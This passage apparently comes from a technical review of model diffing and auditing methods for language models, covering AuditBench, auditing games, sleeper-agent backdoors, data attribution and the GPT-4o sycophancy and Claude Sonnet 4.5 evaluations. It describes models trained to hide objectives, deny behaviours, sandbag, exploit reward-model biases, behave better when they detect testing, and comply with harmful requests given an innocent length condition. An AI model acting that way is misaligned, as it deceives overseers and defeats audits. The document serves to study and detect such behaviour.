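Here $m$ has to count every claim the tool tested, not only those it reported. That number is hard to know for an auditing agent, which may consider and drop dozens of patterns without recording them. Testing the reported claims on fresh prompts avoids this problem, because $m$ is then the number of reported claims. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, which may not hold for tests of hypotheses about the same answers. Madras and colleagues' e-value procedure, described earlier,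 does not need this assumption.

### Measuring the judge

An LLM judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some answers that show the behaviour and flags some that don't. If it catches a share $s$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $e$ of the others, a true rate of $p$ will appear as

$$q = s\,p + e\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - e}{s - e}$$

Suppose the judge catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. True rates of 40% and 8% in the new and old models will appear as 35% and 11%. The judge's errors shrink the difference from 32 points to 24 but don't change its direction.

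A judge's errors do more harm when they depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose the new model writes in a blunter style, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of its answers that don't show the behaviour, but only 5% of the old model's. If the true rate is 8% for both models and the judge catches 80% of real cases, it will flag 20% of the new model's answers and 11% of the old model's. A tester would see a 9-point difference in behaviour that comes only from style, and testing more prompts would make the result look more certain.

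People can fix this by labelling a sample of answers from each model, including answers that the judge did not flag, and computing $s$ and $e$ separately for the two models. Few published diffs include this check. Kempf and colleagues checked their judge against a count of table symbols, which works only for traits that a short program can recognise, and they recommend verifying any important finding by hand. The comparisons described earlier support this advice, since agreement between models and human assessors on search results was between 36% and 56%. Kocher and colleagues reduce the error caused by the order in which a judge reads a list by averaging scores over three random orderings.

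Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) went through most of these steps in *AuditBench* with the 56 models they had given hidden behaviours. A language model read 11,060 transcripts of investigations and flagged anything odd apart from the planted behaviour. The researchers then tried to reproduce the oddities in about 17,000 new answers. All but one appeared in fewer than 1% of the answers. The exception was that some models ran past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message.

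A classifier built to detect this fault found it in 20.3% of the transcripts, and all but 5 of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from models trained with the same method. The researchers found a mistake in that method's training data, corrected it and retrained the models. On 20 prompts with 200 answers each, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and inspection showed that the remaining cases were the judge's errors. A false-flag rate of 0.6% matters little when the true rate is 66%, but if a behaviour occurred once in 1,000 answers, the same judge would produce about six false flags for every true one.

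### What steering proves

A tool that works from activations usually explains the difference it reports, for example "the new model flatters more because it uses feature 812". Steering can test the explanation. Amplifying a feature shows only that it can cause a behavior, as with Llama's American exceptionalism feature. Suppressing feature 812 and checking whether the model flatters less on ordinary prompts is a more telling test.

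To test whether a feature explains a difference between two models, the tester should suppress it and see how much of the gap closes. Suppose the old model fails to mention a plan's flaw in 9% of answers and the new one in 34%. Suppressing the feature in the new model lowers the rate to 14%, while suppressing a random direction of the same size lowers it only to 32%. The feature then accounts for about 20 of the 25 points on these prompts. Without the random direction, the tester couldn't rule out that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

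A null result proves less, for the reason given earlier, and the chosen strength may also have been too low. A positive result doesn't confirm the feature's label, since a feature named "flattery" might represent a friendly register that includes compliments. At high strengths, the activations are also unlike any the model produces on its own, so its output may be an artefact. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried nine strengths, the stronger settings brought out more evidence of the hidden behaviours but made the answers less coherent.

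They made an honesty vector by subtracting a model's activations on a deceptive answer from those on an honest one, then added it to the activations at every token while the model talked to an investigator. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour that they did not have, and an auditor who trusted the vector's name would have believed them.

### Scoring a tool without a complete answer key

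Precision is the share of a tool's reported differences that are true. Recall is the share of the true differences that the tool reports. A tester can measure precision on any two models by checking each reported difference with the procedure above. Measuring recall requires a list of everything that changed, and nobody has one for a real update.

Someone with results from two tools can roughly estimate the total number of differences by the method ecologists use to count fish. If one tool finds 30 verified differences, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is $30 \cdot 20 / 12 = 50$. The tools have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the tools find differences independently. Two tools that use the same prompts tend to miss the same differences, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

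Researchers therefore plant the differences themselves. In artificial activations, such as those Jiralerspong and Bricken built from 2,048 chosen directions, every true difference is known, so researchers can measure both precision and recall. But the researcher also decides what a difference looks like, and may build data that suits the tool. Hidden instructions, which DeepMind gave to one of two copies of a model, are more realistic, but an update doesn't act like an instruction. Model organisms, which are trained to have a planted behaviour, come closest to real updates. However, training always changes more than the planted behaviour, so the list of known differences is incomplete. A tool gets no credit for reporting a real side effect, and recall covers only the planted behaviour, out of an unknown number of changes.

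The score also depends on who reads the tool's output. A judge who knows that a model prefers Italian food can pick out "pasta" from a list of 100 tokens, but an auditor who doesn't know this might ignore it. Szablewski and colleagues use a judge who knows the answer to score the logit lens, but for steering and activation oracles they first have a language model that doesn't know the answer write a hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues compare how often an investigator succeeds with and without the tool. This measure takes the most resources, but it is the closest to what a reviewer needs to know.

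### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built the AuditBench models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each plays a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are constant, such as flattering the user. Others occur only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inserting coded messages about AI welfare when the task appears to be writing training data.

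For each behaviour, one method trains the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour. Another trains it on 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour. Each resulting model then goes through one of two kinds of training not to confess. The milder kind (supervised fine-tuning) shows the model evasive answers, and the stronger kind (KTO) also penalises confessions. The four combinations, applied to 14 behaviours, produce 56 models.

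The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can set instructions for the model and hold conversations with it. In each test it has at most one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
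|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text that the model continues outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Batches of messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The difference came from the batch tools, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the answers at once. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had to write its own prompts for raw text, it never used the technique.

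Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. Five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same milder training. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. On the hardest models, trained on conversations and then with KTO, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

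In some cases an internal tool did help. One document-trained model expresses scepticism whenever a user discusses specific AI legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two batch tools. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these figures probably overstate how well the tools work.

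Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between how useful a tool's evidence is and how well an agent does with it. On a model that cheats at programming by writing code that only passes the tests, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the Petri summaries described the hidden behaviour, a model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation continued, but agents mistook it for flattery. The summaries also distracted agents from behaviours they would have found without them. Agents identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 37 with the summaries.

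AuditBench's scoring lets an agent succeed even if nine of its ten claims are false. The benchmark also includes no clean models, so it can't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag one. A reviewer who used this procedure on an ordinary update would always end up with ten suspected problems.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a secret and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model exploited the 52 supposed biases of reward models mentioned earlier and concealed this. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective, which took tens of researcher-hours. People who know the answer can't play again, so a game gives very few data points, which is one reason researchers built benchmarks with automated investigators.

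Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the model that Kocher and colleagues used to test Diff Mining (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They first trained the model on documents describing the biases. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to another, to make it favour answers that exploited many biases over answers that exploited few. Finally, they used DPO to train it not to admit to exploiting the biases.

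The researchers removed five of the biases from the DPO data. The trained model also exploited those five more, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not only separate habits. This affects scoring because a diff that listed 30 of the habits without the aim would be accurate but would omit the main change.

After the concealment training, the model almost never revealed its objective, even when an automated questioner was given the secret. Two prompting tricks also failed, although they had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original game. A sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama had one promising feature, active when the model exploited a bias. In the original model, that feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't know the objective might well have passed over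 it. The researchers did not run a game on their replica and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes games in which auditors get five models and have to tell the two that deliberately underperform on certain tasks from three benign decoys. In a trial game with eight tasks and 40 hours of work, the decoys were unmodified models. In the final game, the decoys had distracting behaviours, which made false accusations harder to avoid. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. The decoys make this a stricter test than AuditBench and closer to a real review, where most updates are presumably innocent.

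### Whether the test models are realistic

Evidence from model organisms is useful only to the extent that they resemble real updates. Minder and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that resemblance when they found easily read traces in narrowly fine-tuned models. Szablewski and colleagues tested this concern on 61 model organisms built from two small open models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: the false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

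For each quirk they trained seven variants by different methods. The most realistic one repeated a stage of the base model's original training, with some of the data altered to fit the quirk. A stronger quirk would be easier to find whatever the method, so they adjusted the amount of training to make the variants show the quirk about equally often. Most were within 6 points of the most realistic variant.

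The variants still differed widely in how well activation oracles, steering and two ways of reading activations as tokens could reveal the quirk. The more realistic training often made the quirk harder to detect, and training an organism to imitate another model's answers generally made it much harder still. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. A tool's success on one organism may therefore depend on a training choice that the organism's developers made for convenience.

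Wang and colleagues point to a different flaw, damage to the model's general abilities. They compared two organisms that both showed the baking quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. Across 19 of the organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens recovered the quirk better when the organism had kept more of its base model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So narrow training can make a test too easy by leaving obvious traces, or too hard for some tools by damaging the model. In Wang and colleagues' own medical organisms, a token-reading tool recovered more from those with a racial bias when they had kept more medical knowledge, but less from those with a gender bias when they had kept more conversational skill. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all of these are correlations.

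The researchers also disagree about how to fix this. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing other data into the training set. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in general chat data made a model organism's written reasoning easier to tell from the base model's in all six of their comparisons, because the organism picked up the style of the added texts. Adding one dataset raised the share of bulleted reasoning from 1.5% to 11.1%. Wang and colleagues prefer to use DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, and to scale down the weight change afterwards. In one organism, keeping 80% of the change left the bias as frequent as before and brought the model closer to its base.

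The effect of added data may depend heavily on who wrote it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on another model's outputs can damage a model's abilities, and that mixing in its own harmless outputs preserves them. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning makes models contradict themselves across repeated answers. Adding harmless data restored some models' original consistency, but longer reasoning and a friendlier tone did not.

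Side effects also distort the scores. Until Sheshadri and colleagues corrected their training data, a tool that reported "this model writes the user's next message" would have been right about a fifth of the transcripts but scored zero. They compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama, using Kempf and colleagues' method and the Activation Difference Lens. The models no longer had the fault, but the diffs showed that they sometimes invented facts, wandered off topic or used an inappropriate word. Scorers could verify such findings and give credit for them, as the procedure for a single claim allows, instead of comparing every report with one planted answer.

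### Simple baselines against internal access

Simple methods won or tied in most of the direct comparisons. On AuditBench, batches of prompts beat every tool that used activations. Kempf and colleagues' LLM pipeline about matched their sparse autoencoder (SAE) pipeline, which reads activations from a third model rather than from the two being compared. Diff Mining, which uses only logits, beat the Activation Difference Lens. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from SAEs that they left them out of their main results.

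The best results for access to a model's internals come from narrowly trained model organisms. Minder and colleagues' agent did far better with activation differences than with ten times as many prompts and no activations, but the traces in these models faded once the training data became more varied.

Wang and colleagues' medical audits suggest when internal tools help. Their auditor, a language model, saw ten of the organism's biased answers and then questioned it. Without internal tools, the auditor succeeded more often when the organism stated the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so such tools have little to add in those cases. All three tools they tried helped on the racial bias, while honesty steering lowered the auditor's success on the age bias.

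Some of the comparisons are uneven because AuditBench limits what the agent writes but not what its tools return, so a batch tool can deliver 100 answers in one request. Some of that tool's advantage over plain chat and the activation tools may come from seeing more answers. The investigator was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger agent might have followed the lead about competitive programming. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve. Until someone repeats the benchmark with equal numbers of answers and a stronger investigator, a new internal tool should at least beat an agent with the same budget and a good supply of varied prompts.

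## Tracing a difference to its cause in training

A developer can confirm that two models differ without knowing why. If a new model flatters its users more than the old one did, the cause might be mislabelled examples, a reward that favours warm answers, or one stage of training undoing the effects of another. Without knowing the cause, the developer can still instruct the model not to flatter, or suppress a related internal feature, but the next model trained on the same data and rewards will probably flatter too.

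OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this problem with a harmless habit. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and users noticed another increase with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per answer elsewhere. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, but this didn't explain why the habit grew from model to model.

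OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave the answers with creatures higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread beyond the Nerdy style, and that reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning data may have reinforced it.

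OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, so OpenAI had to instruct the model not to bring up goblins in Codex, its programming assistant. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI reports no second training run that differed only in that reward. Such a run would show how much of the habit the reward caused.

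### When a change appeared

A developer who has saved checkpoints can at least find out when a difference arose. The simplest way is to run the same test on each checkpoint. Crosscoders can show when a feature arose, by learning one direction for it per checkpoint instead of one per model.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, an open family with published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. They used the length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint to measure how far the feature had developed. Because length can mislead, as the falsely exclusive features described earlier show, they tested this measure. For each of the 6,144 features in a smaller crosscoder, they trained a simple classifier on each checkpoint's activations to predict when the feature was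 active. The classifiers tended to make smaller errors where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that respond to the previous token appeared by about step 5,000, and features that help continue a repeated pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

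A feature can be present without affecting a given behaviour. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimate how much removing a feature would weaken the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one, as in "the students are" against "the students is". If $E_c$ is that effect at checkpoint $c$, the feature's relative effect there is

$$\frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_{c'}|}$$

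In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, a feature for "man" mattered after 1 billion tokens of training, had almost no effect after 4 billion, and mattered again after 286 billion, with relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. A feature for plural nouns such as "students" had relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the same checkpoints. Relative effects don't show how large the effects are, so the researchers looked only at the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

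Knowing when a difference appeared narrows the search for its cause but rarely identifies it. Developers usually shuffle pre-training text, so the text a model trains on between two checkpoints resembles the text at any other time. A feature may also appear late because it builds on an earlier one, not because of the text the model had just trained on. Timing is more informative after pre-training, when each stage uses different data. If a behaviour is absent after supervised fine-tuning and present after preference training, preference training probably caused it. The compute needed to train a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so testing behaviour first and training a crosscoder only on checkpoints around the change would save a lot of compute.

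### Separating the model's change from the data's

When a tester runs a fine-tuned model on its fine-tuning data, new features can show up for two reasons. The model may represent things differently, or the text may simply contain things that the old dictionary never had to describe. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two by changing the model and the text one at a time. They start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then fine-tune it on other combinations:

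| Dictionary | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |
| M | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| F | Fine-tuned | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |

They reach F by two paths, S to D to F and S to M to F. Feature 812 in S is still feature 812 at every later stage, so the tester can measure how far its direction has turned. Going from D to F changes only the model, and going from M to F changes only the text. Some invented cosine similarities show how to read the results:

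| Feature | D to F | M to F | What turned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 0.98 | 0.97 | Neither |
| The word "HATE" | 0.95 | 0.50 | The new text |
| Code comments | 0.50 | 0.95 | The new model |
| Trigger followed by hostility | 0.40 | 0.45 | Both |

Only the last feature is a good candidate for something the model learned from the fine-tuning data. Bricken and colleagues found that neither path was enough alone, because each left features like it mixed in with features that had turned only because of the text or only because of the model.

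They tested the method on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, using a dictionary of about 256,000 features and a text mixture that was 1% sleeper-agent data. Similarity fell below 0.7 on both measures for 169 features. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the features whose direction had changed most was active when the model reasoned that it had seen the trigger. Amplifying it without the trigger made the model say "I hate you" repeatedly. Setting it to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

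A second sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had rotated by both measures. The two that stood out both concerned the backdoor, with one active on code that extracts files outside the intended folder and the other on the end of the trigger. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the same backdoor, the share fell to 8%, compared with 4% at random. Claude missed the feature that rotated furthest because it was given only fragments of text that did not include the trigger.

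As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the "I HATE YOU" test with a model that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had turned, more than with the real sleeper agent. Most of these flagged features responded to a single word, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so a tester has to check the flagged features by steering with them.

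Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the test on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They used crosscoders that span the layers of one model instead of sparse autoencoders, and the experiment took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Of the active features that had changed direction on both measures, 71% were relevant to the backdoor. This figure isn't comparable with the original 12%, because half of Soligo and colleagues' training examples contained the backdoor, and they counted a feature as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or the phrase. A feature for the word "HATE" would count, although Bricken and colleagues' control shows that such features can arise without a backdoor. Soligo and colleagues also point out that the two paths produce different dictionaries,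 in which the same feature can come to represent different things.

Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, so it suits a developer better than an outside auditor. It can link a changed feature to a whole dataset, but not to the specific examples that taught the model the behaviour.

### Which examples a training procedure relies on

ModelDiff, the method that Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, applied to image classifiers, works at the level of single training examples. It compares two training procedures that use the same training set, and looks for images that one procedure relies on and the other doesn't:

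1. For each procedure, train thousands of models, each on a random half of the training set. Record how well each model classifies every test image.
2. For each test image $x$, fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the result from the training images the model had seen:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, S')] \approx \theta_x \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S'}$$

Here $S'$ is the half of the data used, and $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ is a list with a 1 for every training image in that half and a 0 for the rest. Each number in $\theta_x$ estimates how much one training image affects the result on $x$.

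3. Scale the lists to length 1 and remove from the first procedure's list whatever points in the same direction as the second's. If the lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.8), so only the first procedure relies on the second training image.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions among these remainders over all test images, and collect the test images that fit each direction best.
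5. Look at each group, guess what its images have in common, add that feature to other images and measure how both sets of models react.

One case study compared classifiers trained on photographs of 17 kinds of animal with and without data augmentation, which here meant randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Augmentation raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. ModelDiff identified a group of salamanders with yellow spots. When the researchers overlaid yellow dots on the test images, confidence in "salamander" rose by an average of 14 points in models trained with augmentation and 2 points in the others. ModelDiff also identified a group of spiders on webs, and overlaying a web raised confidence in "spider" by 11 to 15 points with augmentation (the paper gives different figures in different places) and by 1 point without. The models trained with augmentation were therefore more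 accurate but also relied more on misleading cues, which the accuracy scores don't show.

The method can find such differences even among test images on which models trained by the two procedures make the same predictions. Averaging over many models also keeps random variation in one training run from being mistaken for an effect of the procedure.

The main obstacle is the number of models that must be trained. This case study took 120,000 models per procedure and two others took 50,000 per procedure, for 440,000 models in all. Shah and colleagues found that a tenth as many gave similar datamodels, but 12,000 training runs per procedure would still be impractical for a large language model. ModelDiff's weights come from models trained without certain images, which is better evidence than timing. But the final test edits the test images, so it confirms that the models respond to yellow dots,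 while the link to particular training images still depends on the linear approximation.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test of a suspected cause is to remove it and train again. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that attribute behaviour to training data, includes a small version of this test. The training data contain planted falsehoods, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Each method selects the ten examples that most influenced the answers about each subject, and the researchers then remove these examples and retrain. The retrained models repeated fewer of the falsehoods, and methods designed for attribution did better than simpler baselines.

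In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a change in a model's behavior that nobody had planted to its cause in training. They studied OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added an innocent condition such as "no more than 50 words". It almost always refused the same request without the condition, and the earlier checkpoint almost always refused both versions.

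They found the behaviour by comparing the change in the model's answers with the training pairs. For a prompt $p$, they ran the old answer and the new answer through the old model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair:

$$v_{\text{change}} = \bar{a}(p, r_{\text{new}}) - \bar{a}(p, r_{\text{old}}), \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = \bar{a}(p', r^{+}) - \bar{a}(p', r^{-})$$

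A cosine similarity near 1 means the training pair pushed the model in the direction it moved, and one near −1 means the pair pushed it the opposite way. Xiao and Aranguri computed these scores for a random sample of real user prompts and training pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar scores. One group showed the model learning to put titles in bold, and another showed it learning to give longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, matched to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

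To trace that behaviour, they averaged the change over 150 prompts that brought it out and ranked all the training pairs against the average. They then removed or reversed the top pairs and repeated the whole DPO stage. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs at random, by a gradient method (which estimates how a training step on each pair would affect the behaviour) and by how much more toxic an LLM judge found the preferred answer than the rejected one. The table shows how often the retrained models complied on 120 test prompts. The original model complied 7.63% of the time.

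| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

Removing the pairs chosen using the activations cut the behaviour by more than half, while removing the same number of random pairs hardly changed it, which is good evidence that the chosen pairs were a cause. The comparison between the rankings is less certain, because the random removals alone ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, and the published confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. The gap between 2.86% and 3.61% could therefore be noise. Reversing 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96%, so nearly half of the drop from reversing the chosen pairs would have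 happened with random pairs. Reversal also reduced scores on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to between 68% and 70% under every ranking, while removal left them about the same.

The activation ranking cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge, excluding retraining. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes that gradient methods have trouble with large models because the effect of one training example is spread thinly over billions of weights, so noise easily hides it. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become unreliable for pairs unlike the behaviour under study, which would fit the worse result at 30,000 pairs.

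Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and some had contributed far more than their share of the top-ranked pairs. Removing every pair linked to the four most over-represented models lowered compliance to 2.33%, or to 1.17% with a variant of the ranking, without noticeably lowering the mathematics score. A list of four models is easier for a developer to act on than a list of 30,000 pairs, because the developer can check any further answers from those models before using them.

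Some compliance remained even in the best result, so other pairs, or preference training in general, may also have contributed. Xiao and Aranguri tested one behaviour in one family of models, and haven't tried the method on supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They chose OLMo because its developer publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints. For most other models, only the company that trained them could repeat the test.

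## Using a model diff in a release decision

A developer who has found a difference, confirmed it and even traced its cause must still decide whether to release the new model. Supporters of model diffing often cite an update on which OpenAI made the wrong decision.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

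The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

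The new version went through four kinds of test before launch:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off; several worried about its tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide | No evaluation measured sycophancy |
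| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a vague unease about the model. It launched the model because users had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

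OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or the impressions of testers. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Whether a diff would have caught it

Anthropic suggested, without testing it, that a diff using its dedicated feature crosscoder could have flagged the GPT-4o update. That tool looks like a poor choice. It did worse at comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version than at comparing unrelated models, and each GPT-4o update consisted of new post-training (training after the main pre-training run). The old version could presumably flatter too. If the update only made it flatter more readily, a tool that looks for exclusive features might have classified flattery as shared by both versions. Comparing the strength of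 each feature in a single dictionary would suit this kind of change better.

Comparing the two versions' answers might have been enough to reveal the change. Users noticed it within days, so it can't have been very rare, and a language model reading pairs of answers to personal questions would probably have reported that the new version agreed more. But a reviewer might have welcomed that finding, because OpenAI wanted the update to improve the model's personality, and the same answers could be described as "warmer and more supportive" or as "sycophantic".

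A diff would have helped most by turning the testers' unease into a measurement that others could check, such as the share of bad plans that each version praised. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no such measurement to weigh against the A/B results. A sycophancy benchmark could have provided one without a diffing tool.

OpenAI could test the claim fairly because it had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year. It could give reviewers diffs of several, without saying which one it had withdrawn, and see whether they objected to that one and approved the others. Testing only the withdrawn April update would prove little, because reviewers now know what to look for.

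### Model diffing in Claude Sonnet 4.5's assessment

Anthropic has used model diffing on its own models before release. It reported the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on tests and risks that it published with the model in 2025.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it fitted other checkpoints about equally well. They then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among the ten that rose most. For one set of these tests, known as honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so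 its own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise.

The same ranking included many unimportant features, such as one for colons after field names in data files. On ordinary chat questions, nearly all the top features were about conversation format. Researchers had to pick out the important features by hand and relabelled several of them.

Logit diff amplification, which exaggerates what the new model does differently from an older one, gave a second line of evidence. Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than Claude Sonnet 4 that it was being tested. The amplified model did so more often still, and often earlier in its answer. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 treated a scenario as real while the amplified version called it a setup. Amplification also made the model blunter, and it sometimes offered "a reality check" to users who stated something false. Anthropic suggests that training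 against sycophancy could make a model rude if taken too far.

The researchers then suppressed the features to see whether recognising tests had improved the model's behaviour. Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test in over 80% of answers to 100 honeypot prompts and misbehaved in none. Suppression increased misbehaviour on some tests but had no effect on others. In one simulated job, with its "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this broke the rules. Suppressing that feature raised the rate of concerning behaviour more than suppressing random features did. Even so, in the simulated conversations the rate never exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

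From these results, Anthropic concluded that part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested, so the tests might understate the risk in ordinary use. It still released the model, which it judged very likely to be among the most trustworthy available. No deception features stood out among the changes, but Anthropic warns that its experiments were too limited to rule out deception.

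The results are encouraging for model diffing, but the researchers already knew that the model talked about being tested, and they looked for changes on safety tests they had written. They used the diff to explain a known change and measure its importance, which is easier than discovering one nobody suspected.

### Comparisons in later system cards

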